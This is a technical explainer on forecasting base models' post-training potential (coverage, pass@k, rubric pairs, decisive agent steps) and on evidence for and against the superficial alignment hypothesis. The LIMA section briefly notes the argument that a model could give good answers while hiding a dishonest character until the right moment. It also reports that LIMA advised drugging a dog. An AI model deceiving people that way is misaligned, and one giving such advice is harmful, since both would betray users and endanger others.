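Pass@k depends on a more general property called coverage, the probability a model gives to good responses to each prompt. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that coverage explains why a model that is better at predicting text can be a worse starting point for post-training.

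Two models can have the same average loss even when they give very different probabilities to the right answers. Suppose that ten prompts each have one right answer. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 on all ten. Model B gives it a probability of almost 1 on nine of them and 1/1024 on the tenth. The loss on a prompt, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Model A's loss is therefore one bit on every prompt, while model B's is almost zero on nine prompts and ten bits on the tenth. Both models average about one bit per prompt.

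With 16 attempts at each prompt, model A will almost certainly solve all ten, since its chance of failing all 16 attempts at any one prompt is 1 in 65,536. Model B has only a 1.6% chance of solving the tenth. With a single attempt at each prompt, model B solves nine and model A about five. A developer who went by first-attempt accuracy would therefore choose model B, even though reinforcement learning could improve it little, because it has almost no room to improve on nine prompts and almost never succeeds on the tenth.

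Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, π is a source of good responses, y is a response drawn from it, and π̂ is the base model. The profile is the share of good responses to which the base model gives at most 1/N of the probability that the source gives them. A low value means good coverage. For N = 16, model A has a value of 0, and model B has a value of 0.1 because one prompt in ten falls below the threshold.

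N corresponds to the number of attempts allowed. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that, with about N samples, the shortfall from the best achievable reward is proportional to Cov_N, so good coverage is necessary and sufficient for the method to work. They say the need for coverage in reinforcement learning is less well understood.

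The average loss and the coverage profile describe the same quantity, the logarithm of the ratio π/π̂. The average of this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the part of a model's loss that remains after subtracting the unavoidable entropy of the text. The coverage profile is the chance that the logarithm exceeds log N. A low average does put a limit on the profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\log (N/e)}$$

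But the limit is often too loose to be useful. It implies that reaching a shortfall of ε takes roughly exp(D_KL/ε) attempts. With a divergence of 2 over a whole response and a target shortfall of 10%, that is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million attempts. The divergence generally grows with the length of the response, so the limit also implies that long answers are out of reach, when they plainly aren't.

Chen and colleagues' main result is that training on next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves the average loss, and that coverage need not get worse as responses get longer. In their simplest example, a source produces one outcome with a small probability, say 1 in 1,000. If that outcome never occurs in the training data, the model that fits the data best gives it a probability of zero, and the divergence is infinite because the outcome can still occur. But the coverage profile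 is only 0.001, because the model fails on just one response in a thousand.

In models trained on a graph reasoning task, the divergence fell throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse. Divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for a small number of attempts, but coverage was the better predictor for larger numbers. Longer problems produced a proportionally larger divergence at the end of training but had no effect on coverage.

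The theory assumes that the pretraining data contain good responses to the task. Nobody can compute the coverage profile for a real base model, because this would require the true probability of each response in the pretraining data. The exception is distillation, where the source is another model whose probabilities are available. Otherwise, developers have to rely on substitutes, most obviously pass@k.

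Pass@k also seems to work better than accuracy for measuring models after SFT and before reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that high scores after SFT can be misleading about the final result. When they fine-tuned on the shortest examples, scores rose faster than with randomly chosen ones, but the models ended up significantly worse after reinforcement learning. Short examples tend to be simple and alike, so the model may have become reliable at a narrow range of solutions, much like model B. According to Qu's summary of the work, a higher score after SFT sometimes even went with a lower one at the end, and both pass@k at large k and the loss on held-out examples were better predictors. The result for held-out loss is consistent with Chen and colleagues, who show only that average loss can mislead.

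### Comparing good answers with slightly worse ones

Pass@k requires that a base model can produce complete answers and that a program can check them. Neither is realistic for medical advice or creative writing. Li and colleagues therefore developed RuDE (rubric-based discriminative evaluation), which tests whether a base model can tell a good response from a worse one.

Each pair of responses starts from a question and a rubric, a list of criteria for the answer. Google's Gemini-3-Pro writes a response, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks it against each criterion, and Gemini revises it until it meets them all. Gemini then writes a second response of about the same length that violates a chosen number of criteria and meets the rest, and GPT-4.1 checks that too. In one pair, a hospital pharmacist asks about the dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys, for an 85-year-old with poor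 kidney function. Both responses recommend the same safer treatment and the same reduced dose, but the better one also includes a question about local antibiotic resistance patterns.

The score is the share of pairs in which the base model gives the better response a higher likelihood:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\ell_\theta(y^+\mid x) > \ell_\theta(y^-\mid x)\}\right]$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, y⁺ the good response and y⁻ the degraded one. The reasoning is that post-training will have to shift probability towards responses like y⁺, and a model that already prefers them has less far to go.

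Li and colleagues made 28,683 pairs from four existing tests, covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions and creative writing. They checked 100 pairs by hand and agreed with the labels on 92. The scores depended heavily on how they degraded the responses. When a model rewrote just one passage of a good response, the rewriting left visible signs of editing, and two Qwen3 base models of very different sizes scored 79.2% and 80.6%. The full procedure separated the same models more clearly, with averages of 61.5% and 70.9%.

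Across 16 base models, RuDE scores correlated at above 0.9 with the results of the finished versions on the original tests. Three Qwen models also went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning on HealthBench. Before this training, Qwen2.5-14B had scored 63.6% on the medical pairs, Qwen3-4B 53.9% and Qwen2.5-7B 40.7%. The models ranked in the same order afterwards, with Qwen3-4B beating the older and larger Qwen2.5-7B. This is a fairer test than comparing finished models from different developers, because all three had the same reinforcement learning. But with only three models, a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

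A more awkward problem is that some scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing. The base model sees two solved examples and then both responses, labelled A and B, and has to choose between them. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% across the four fields. If a weak model sometimes failed to give a usable answer, its score would partly measure its familiarity with the question format rather than its ability to judge the quality of medical advice. That familiarity may still help predict the results of post-training, since a model with more instruction data in its midtraining probably has a head start.

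Li and colleagues regard a high score as necessary but not sufficient, because a model might recognise a good response without being able to write one.

### The decisive step of an agent's run

Yu and colleagues solve the problem of base models that can't work as agents by letting another model do most of the work. They recorded successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on software tasks. They then replayed each run and used the task's own tests to find the step at which the accumulated changes first passed. This is the decisive step:

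$$T^{*} = \min\{T \in C : V(P_{\le T}) = 1\}$$

where C is the set of steps that changed code, P≤T is the combined change up to step T, and V is 1 if the tests pass. Everything before T* becomes the prompt for the base model, and the action taken at T* is known to complete the repair. Three measurements start from this point.

**Decisive-action BPB** measures how much probability the base model gives to the recorded action. BPB stands for bits per byte:

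$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_{j\in S}\log_2 p_\theta(t_j\mid t_{1:j-1})}{|B|}$$

The sum runs over the tokens t of the action, and |B| is the action's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes makes models with different vocabularies comparable. Suppose one model splits a 100-byte text into 20 tokens and needs 2 bits per token, while another splits it into 25 tokens and needs 1.8 bits per token. The second model has the lower loss per token, but it needs 45 bits for the whole text (0.45 BPB), while the first needs 40 (0.40 BPB). Yu and colleagues leave out the brackets and labels that surround an agent's commands, because a base model may assign these a low probability for reasons unrelated to programming.

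**Patch MCQ** is a multiple-choice question. It shows the recorded action alongside three alternatives that other models produced at the same point and that failed the tests. The base model can write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it chooses a letter. Base models often favour a particular letter, so the team asks each question four times, moving the options round, and averages the probabilities for each option o:

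$$\bar p(o) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r=0}^{3} p_\theta\big(\ell_r(o)\mid u_r\big)$$

where u_r is the r-th version of the question and ℓ_r(o) is the letter that option o has in it. The option with the highest average counts as the model's answer.

**Prefix-conditioned pass@K** lets the base model take over at the decisive step. It has up to three steps to finish the repair, and any change that passes the tests counts, whether or not it resembles the recorded one. The score is the share of runs in which at least one of K continuations succeeds:

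$$\text{pass@}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{1\le j\le K} V_i\big(P_i + \hat y_{ij}\big)$$

where n is the number of runs, P_i is the combined change before the decisive step of run i, and ŷ_ij is the base model's j-th continuation of that run. The maximum is 1 if any of the K continuations passes the tests and 0 if none does. Getting a base model to act at all took some effort. Left alone, it often carried on writing the transcript, inventing the results of commands it had never run. Yu and colleagues had to supply the opening characters of a command, which in one trial raised the share of usable actions from 27% to 50%.

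To avoid predicting a test from its own questions, the team took the runs for their main results from DeepSWE, a separate set of software tasks. The rank correlations over the ten base models were:

| Measurement | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive-action BPB | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.833 |
| Patch MCQ | 0.867 | 0.927 | 0.796 |
| Prefix-conditioned pass@32 | 0.951 | 0.945 | 0.930 |

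All three did better than RepoBench, the best of the ordinary programming tests. The base models also differed much more on these measurements. On the DeepSWE runs, the base of DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 45.8% of the repairs within 32 attempts and the base of Nemotron 3 Nano completed 2.5%.

### What correlations across ten models can establish

These correlations are less conclusive than they look, partly because they come from so few models. A standard approximation puts the 95% range for RepoBench's 0.830 at about 0.4 to 0.96, so its disadvantage could be largely due to chance. Yu and colleagues give no such ranges, but they warn readers against drawing conclusions from small differences.

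The ten models also differ so much in general strength that they are easy to rank. APTBench is an earlier multiple-choice test of base models' potential as agents. Yu and colleagues checked 1,682 of its software questions and judged 43% of them invalid, usually because the official answer was wrong or another option was equally good. In one question, two options had identical wording and only one counted as correct. Yet the average score on its software questions still correlated at 0.879 with SWE-bench Verified. One of its sub-scores, for predicting what an agent would do next in a research task in Chinese, correlated at 0.988, higher than any figure in the table above. Chinese research tasks are unlikely to be a better measure of software repair than software tasks are. More likely, almost any sufficiently demanding test will put these ten models in roughly the right order.

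Yu and colleagues also had the base models answer Patch MCQ by picking whichever of the four options had the lowest BPB. They got 26.9% of the DeepSWE questions right, while guessing would give 25%. So a low BPB doesn't mean a model can tell a working repair from a broken one, even though BPB predicts very well which model will become the better agent. Averaging BPB over every step of a run, not just the decisive ones, already gave a correlation of 0.915. BPB may mostly reflect how familiar a model is with code and with the way agents write.

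This matters because other companies' models wrote the text. A base model that has seen many runs by GPT or Claude models in midtraining will predict another such run more easily, whether or not it is a better programmer. RuDE has the same weakness, since Gemini wrote both responses in every pair. Such a base model may really be better prepared, because developers often use the outputs of strong models in post-training too, but the measurement then partly reflects the training data that two models share. Prefix-conditioned pass@K has less of this weakness because it accepts any working repair, although the base model still has to continue from another model's work.

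Finally, each developer in these comparisons post-trained its own models. The ten models in NVIDIA's study come from only seven developers, and a company that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too. A base model's score could then predict the finished model's score even if the base contributed little to it. However, three of the bases kept their order when NVIDIA fine-tuned them in the same way. Developers often have to choose between checkpoints of a single model that differ by only a point or two. Kimi K2's finished version beat Qwen3.5's by a similar margin, 2.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, and decisive-action BPB and prefix-conditioned pass@32 ranked the two bases in opposite orders.

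These measurements therefore seem good enough to rule out a poor base model before post-training it, but nobody has yet shown that developers can use them to choose between two good ones.

### Predicting which problems will improve

Even an accurate forecast of a model's overall score does not show which problems it will learn to solve. Developers make assumptions about this when they select problems for reinforcement learning, usually preferring those the model already solves sometimes. Duan (2026) tested how accurate such assumptions are in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*

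Duan compared two models with 1.5 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 18 models that various groups had made from them, mostly by reinforcement learning. The test used up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Duan sampled 256 answers to most problems from each starting model and 64 from each trained one, then focused on problems that the starting model solved at least once but in less than about 10% of attempts. The gain on a problem is the increase in its success rate from the starting model to the trained one.

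A low correlation between a predictor and these gains could mean that the predictor is poor or that the gains are mostly random. To tell which, Duan measured how consistently the same problems improved across independent training runs. This consistency provides an estimate of R, the reliability of the average gain. A predictor's expected correlation with the average gain is at most √R, which was about 0.9 for both models. A predictor with correlation ρ therefore accounts for a share ρ²/R of the predictable variation.

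The gains were far from random, but measurements on the starting model predicted them badly. Its success rate on a problem correlated with the gain at only 0.19 for the DeepSeek model and 0.29 for the Qwen model. These correlations somewhat understate the success rate's predictive value, because it can't vary much among problems chosen for being rarely solved. The likelihood of a correct solution did somewhat better. The best single predictor was the success rate of a larger model from the same family, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45, and combining all the measurements didn't predict the gains any better. The measurements accounted for at most 30% and 24% of the predictable variation. Predicting the final success rate was about twice as easy, because it partly reflects what the model could do at the start.

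Duan found that the gains of one trained model predicted those of another, from a different group, better than any measurement tested on the starting model. For the DeepSeek model, the average correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.36 for the best measurement on the starting model. For the Qwen model, the figures were 0.34 and 0.17. Part of the correlation between the two models' gains comes from subtracting the same estimate of the starting success rate from both, so that errors in the estimate affect both alike. With separate estimates, the figures were 0.37 and 0.28 for DeepSeek, and 0.28 and 0.16 for Qwen.

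Groups that started from the same model thus improved performance on many of the same problems, even though they used different data and methods. Labels for the problems' topics, number of steps and other visible features explained almost none of this pattern. On problems that both starting models could sometimes solve, the gains from the two models correlated at only 0.25. Duan concludes that the pattern belongs to the base model. However, the two starting models are closely related, because DeepSeek made its model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on reasoning written by R1. If the pattern changed this much between them, it depends on the exact checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts, and SFT can alter it. Duan also allowed the DeepSeek model about ten times as many tokens per answer, which may account for some of the difference.

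A new base model has no existing derivative to learn from, but the developer can still start training it and measure its progress. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) run the first 100 steps of fine-tuning and predict the full run's score from measurements of those steps, such as how fast the loss falls, and statistics about the dataset. On 370 runs that the predictor hadn't seen, its typical error was about 1.5 percentage points. Their method comes closer to measuring a model's learning aptitude (how readily it learns) than any score from an untouched base model. So far, though, they have used it to choose data and settings for a given model, not to choose the model itself.

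## Training on demonstrations and preferences, and how little data it can take

Developers usually train a base model on demonstrations first and then on preferences. Both steps can change the model's behaviour a great deal with very little data. In 2023 this finding led a team from Meta and several universities to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability comes from pretraining and that post-training mainly sets style and format. Researchers still disagree about the hypothesis, partly because they define it differently.

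### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer first puts every prompt and its response into a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical template, which consists of a start-of-text marker, a label for the user's turn, the instruction, a label for the assistant's turn, the response and an end marker. The wording of the labels seems to matter little, since the paper's conclusions held when single letters replaced "user" and "assistant". When people later use the model, software puts their messages into the same layout, so that a response is the likely continuation.

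Training then works as in pretraining, except that the loss covers only the response:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

Here k is the number of pairs, xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ is its response. The model reads the prompt but isn't trained to predict it. For a 40-token prompt and a 300-token response, the inner sum has 300 terms, plus one for the end marker, which teaches the model to stop. Developers leave the prompt out of the sum by convention, because an assistant never has to write the user's messages. Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues, also from 2024, in which including the prompt gave better results.

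SFT datasets are small, so developers usually train on them for several passes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), who proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, made 15 passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 32, or fewer than 500 weight updates. They then chose a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth passes by reading its answers, because a model's loss on held-out responses was a poor guide to the quality of its answers.

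### Preference pairs and the reference model

Demonstrations show a model what to write but not what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. For a prompt x with a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

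π_θ is the model being trained, and the reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of it from before DPO began, usually the SFT model. Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less likely a response has become during training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two changes into a number between 0 and 1, and β, often around 0.1, sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

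At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the better response 7.4 times as likely as it was and the worse one a twentieth as likely. The logarithms are then about 2 and −3, their difference is 5, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.47. The more widely the model separates a pair, the less that pair contributes to further updates.

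The formula comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers first train a separate reward model on the pairs, then train the language model to earn a high reward r without moving far from the reference. The best possible solution to that problem has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

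Z(x) cannot be computed because it is a sum over every possible response. But one can solve the equation for r, and the standard model of preferences uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. The result is the DPO loss, which requires neither a reward model nor sampling new responses during training.

The equation also shows why the starting model matters. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response with zero probability stays at zero, and a very unlikely one needs an enormous reward to become common. In practice, DPO doesn't follow this solution exactly. Changing the weights for one response also affects others that appear in no pair. And because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses in a pair, it can fall even while the better response becomes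 less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster.

### Low-rank adapters

Both SFT and DPO can update every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is much cheaper, because it freezes the weights and trains only a small addition. Each weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and r, the rank, is a small number. Only A and B change during training, and together they contain r × (d_in + d_out) numbers.

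A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models with 7 billion weights, has 16,777,216 weights. The two matrices of a rank-8 adapter, A and B, together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. At 16 bits per weight, the adapter takes up 131 kilobytes and the full matrix 34 megabytes, but the adapter can change the full matrix's output in only eight independent directions. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, the developer can add the product BA to the full matrix W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

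Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis often cite adapters as evidence. They argue that if changing the equivalent of 0.4% of a base model's weights is enough to make it useful, the other weights must already contain most of what is needed for the task.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues hypothesised that alignment teaches a model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They drew the testable conclusion that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

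"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used 1,000 training examples, each a prompt paired with a response. Community question-and-answer sites supplied 400, wikiHow articles 200 and a Reddit forum for short fiction 150. The researchers wrote 200 and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers then fine-tuned the version of LLaMA, an early Meta model, with 65 billion weights on these examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning.

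Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models, and rated LIMA's as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. The LIMA team read 50 of its responses and judged half of them excellent and six of them failures.

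More data of the same kind didn't help. In tests with a 7-billion-weight model, training on up to 16 times as many examples from the question-and-answer sites left ChatGPT's ratings of the responses unchanged, while filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA's training set had no conversations of several turns, and adding 30 of them cut its failures in live conversations from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46.

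The evidence has obvious limits. The 43% includes ties, and members of the team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Other members wrote the training examples, but the paper acknowledges significant contact between the two groups beforehand. *LIMA* also reports no scores on standard benchmarks, which an online post titled *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* criticises. The post also argues on theoretical grounds that a small set of good answers can't rule out a dishonest or harmful character. A base model has learned to imitate such people as well as helpful ones, and a dishonest person would write the same good answers until the right moment came. A commenter replied that the hypothesis doesn't claim to rule anything out, which is a reasonable reading of its text. But LIMA's safety results fall well short of what an assistant needs. With 13 safety examples in its training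 data, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, and to six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user proposed to slip something into a noisy dog's food, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

### No fine-tuning, no instructions

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* took the argument further by dropping fine-tuning. Before testing URIAL, a prompt that gets a base model to act as an assistant, the team examined how much post-training changes a model. They had a post-trained model write an answer, then checked how highly its base model ranked each token given the text before it. For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the large differences involved words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and these differences became rarer later in the answer. Facts, such as the name and weight of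 a dog breed, usually came at positions where the two models agreed.

These percentages understate the difference, because at every position the base model was continuing the post-trained model's text. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would still be outside the base model's top three choices, and a few of those decide whether the text becomes an answer at all. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where a weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated.

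The team tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the responses to 800 of them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the other 200 for safety. Mistral-7B with the URIAL prompt averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70B with URIAL also scored higher than its post-trained version, 4.74 to 4.67, but the weaker Llama-2-7B scored lower than its post-trained version, 4.33 to 4.47. All the open models, prompted or fine-tuned, were behind OpenAI's models in coding and mathematics.

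Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the responses from the LIMA dataset but left the instructions blank. A language model then compared its answers with those of the same base model fine-tuned normally on LIMA, using AlpacaEval with a correction for length. The model trained on responses alone won 43.3% of the comparisons (50% would mean equal quality), while the untuned base model won 2.4%. Training on responses alone probably worked because the base model could already match questions to answers. Given an instruction, the base model assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the fine-tuned model did. But it assigned both responses a lower probability than text that wasn't an answer.

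Training on a single narrow task also worked to some extent. A model fine-tuned only on school mathematics problems won 23.7% of comparisons and one fine-tuned only on poems won 22.9%, and both answered ordinary questions normally. The exception was a model fine-tuned on chess games, which answered almost everything with more chess.

The team even managed it without training, by writing three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities as it generates text. The rules gradually raise the chance of ending the response, lower the chance of repeating a token, and apply a fixed adjustment to each of 15 particular tokens, for example making "I" and "should" less likely. None of the rules uses any information about what the user asked. With them, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons.

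A win rate of 24% against a lightly tuned model is a low standard, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that only one of the three answers they print from the rule-based model is really good. Because developers sometimes add instructions to pretraining data, they repeated the fine-tuning experiments on an early OLMo model whose developers hadn't deliberately done so, and got similar results. Kung and Peng (2023) had earlier found something similar in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*. They trained the model T5 on task descriptions stripped of everything except the permitted outputs, or on examples with wrong answers. It did about as well as when trained on the originals, which suggests that it had mostly learned what form an answer should take.

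### What further examples add

LIMA, URIAL and Hewitt and colleagues' models all did well when people or language models judged their answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether such judgements are reliable. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA dataset and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a school arithmetic test. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of the test problems right and the GSM8K copy 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, using the LIMA team's instructions for judges, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24%. The accuracy gap may partly reflect the answer format, which only the GSM8K copy had practised. But a judge that almost never chooses the more accurate model is clearly responding to style, so the other studies are weaker evidence about anything except style.

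Raghavendra and colleagues then fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. The scores followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where P is the score in per cent, D the number of examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. For Llama-3-8B in mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The fitted curve gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, so ten times as many examples multiply the score by 1.35. In coding, where b is 23.43, they multiply it by only 1.10. The law must fail eventually, since it predicts a perfect mathematics score at about 280,000 examples, but there was no sign of a plateau in the range tested. LIMA's plateau probably has more to do with what its judges were measuring.

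The team had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers to see what was improving. Format errors were almost gone after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling. The total number of mistakes correlated more strongly with reasoning errors than with format errors, but for mathematics the r² values were close (0.98 for reasoning and 0.93 for format), and each comes from only a handful of models.

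They also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after the model's training data ended, and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other needed a further step, such as who that artist's father is. They then either fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the facts or put the relevant fact in the prompt. A second version of the model had first gone through fine-tuning on older questions that need several steps. The percentages of correct answers were:

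| Model | Question | Without the facts | Fine-tuned on the facts | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Direct | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Base | Further step | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Trained on multi-step questions | Direct | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Trained on multi-step questions | Further step | 27 | 55 | 71 |

The direct questions were also the training prompts, so good scores on them after fine-tuning could be memorisation. The questions with a further step are better evidence, because the model had to combine the new fact with something it already knew. Scores on those questions roughly doubled or tripled after fine-tuning, so post-training can add usable knowledge. But models still often invented details about the events, and a hundred facts is very few compared with what a model learns in pretraining.

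### Post-training as elicitation

Lambert agrees with much of the hypothesis but thinks people learned the wrong lesson from *LIMA*. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its results on tests of chat quality. But he says these gains don't always carry over to harder abilities, and that this is why Meta wouldn't train its own chat models on the LIMA dataset alone. He also rejects the word "superficial", because a model that learns to write out a long chain of reasoning changes the format of its answers but also gets more of them right.

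Lambert describes post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". He keeps the hypothesis's claim that ability comes from the base model but drops its claim that a small dataset is enough to bring it out. The main counterargument is that post-training teaches specific skills. Lambert cites the mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct 2, where scores kept rising as training data grew to 14.3 million examples. He replies that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now achieves more than supervised training on millions. This suggests to him that the ability was already there, although researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning only draws out what a base model can already do.

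On Raghavendra and colleagues' fitted line, 100 examples already give Llama-3-8B more than half the mathematics score it reaches with 7,500. People who think fine-tuning elicits existing skills can point to the gain from the first 100 examples, while those who think it teaches new skills can point to the gain from the rest. Lambert admits that it's hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and says it is often safer to assume that it appeared in pretraining. This seems sound as practical advice, but it makes the elicitation theory difficult to refute. He also counts midtraining as part of post-training. If we count it as part of making the base model instead, some of the gains he credits to elicitation come from next-token training on selected text.

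### Measuring adaptation in bits

Words such as "knowledge", "capabilities" and "superficial" are vague enough to allow this kind of disagreement. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, ICML 2026) replaces them with the length of a computer program.

They define a task T as a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches it:

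$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

A second quantity allows the program to use a model's weights, θ, without counting their length:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

A program that solved 90% of school arithmetic problems from scratch would have to contain everything needed to read English and plan a solution. If it could use a language model, it might need little more than a good prompt. The difference in length between the shortest programs of each kind is the amount of information the model contains about the task. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, many tasks of practical interest require a long program on their own but only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot program length against score rather than setting a threshold for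 either.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so they looked for short programs that work, each of which puts an upper limit on the complexity. All were Python scripts, and the standard software libraries didn't count towards their length. Some scripts contained a prompt, others a small set of training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, and others a trained LoRA adapter. They used the model to compress the text. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so examples to which it assigns high probability take up very little space.

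They tested SmolLM3, a Hugging Face model with 3 billion weights, and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3. Without adaptation, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The Python script accounts for most of that length, leaving at most about 190 bytes for everything specific to arithmetic. A program of similar size raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Instruction following needed larger programs, and the best scores came from those of a little over a megabyte.

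Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, small training sets among the medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. The arguments from prompts, from few examples and from few changed weights are therefore all ways of finding a short program, so they can be compared directly. The number of changed weights is a poor measure of information. Storing the result of fine-tuning at one bit per weight, as one compression method does, takes 3 billion bits for SmolLM3, while the team's largest training set takes about 30 million.

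### Gigabytes before, kilobytes after

The last few points of a score require a much longer program than the first. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%. SmolLM3 was the extreme case, as its pretrained version needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its highest score, 58.4%. After post-training it scored 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made hardly any difference.

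Before post-training, the program has to contain all the information that adapts the model to the task. Afterwards that information is in the weights, which the definition doesn't count, and the program only has to prompt the model with the question. The shorter program therefore doesn't show that adapting the model took little information. SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data, or about 150 gigabytes. Some of this data was based on GSM8K's training problems, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect. As a check, they added translation and a test of logical inference.

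SmolLM3's longest program was most likely a complete fine-tuned copy of the model, since storing 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes about 6 gigabytes. The team made such copies by training on a dataset of about 4 megabytes. In principle, a program could contain that dataset and repeat the training, so the true complexity is probably megabytes at most. Olmo 3 7B's best pretrained score on GSM8K, 67.6%, needed only about 0.6 megabytes.

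In most of the experiments, the "pretrained" checkpoint also predates midtraining. Midtraining more than doubled Olmo 3 7B's average mathematics score, so some of the apparent effect of post-training probably comes from midtraining.

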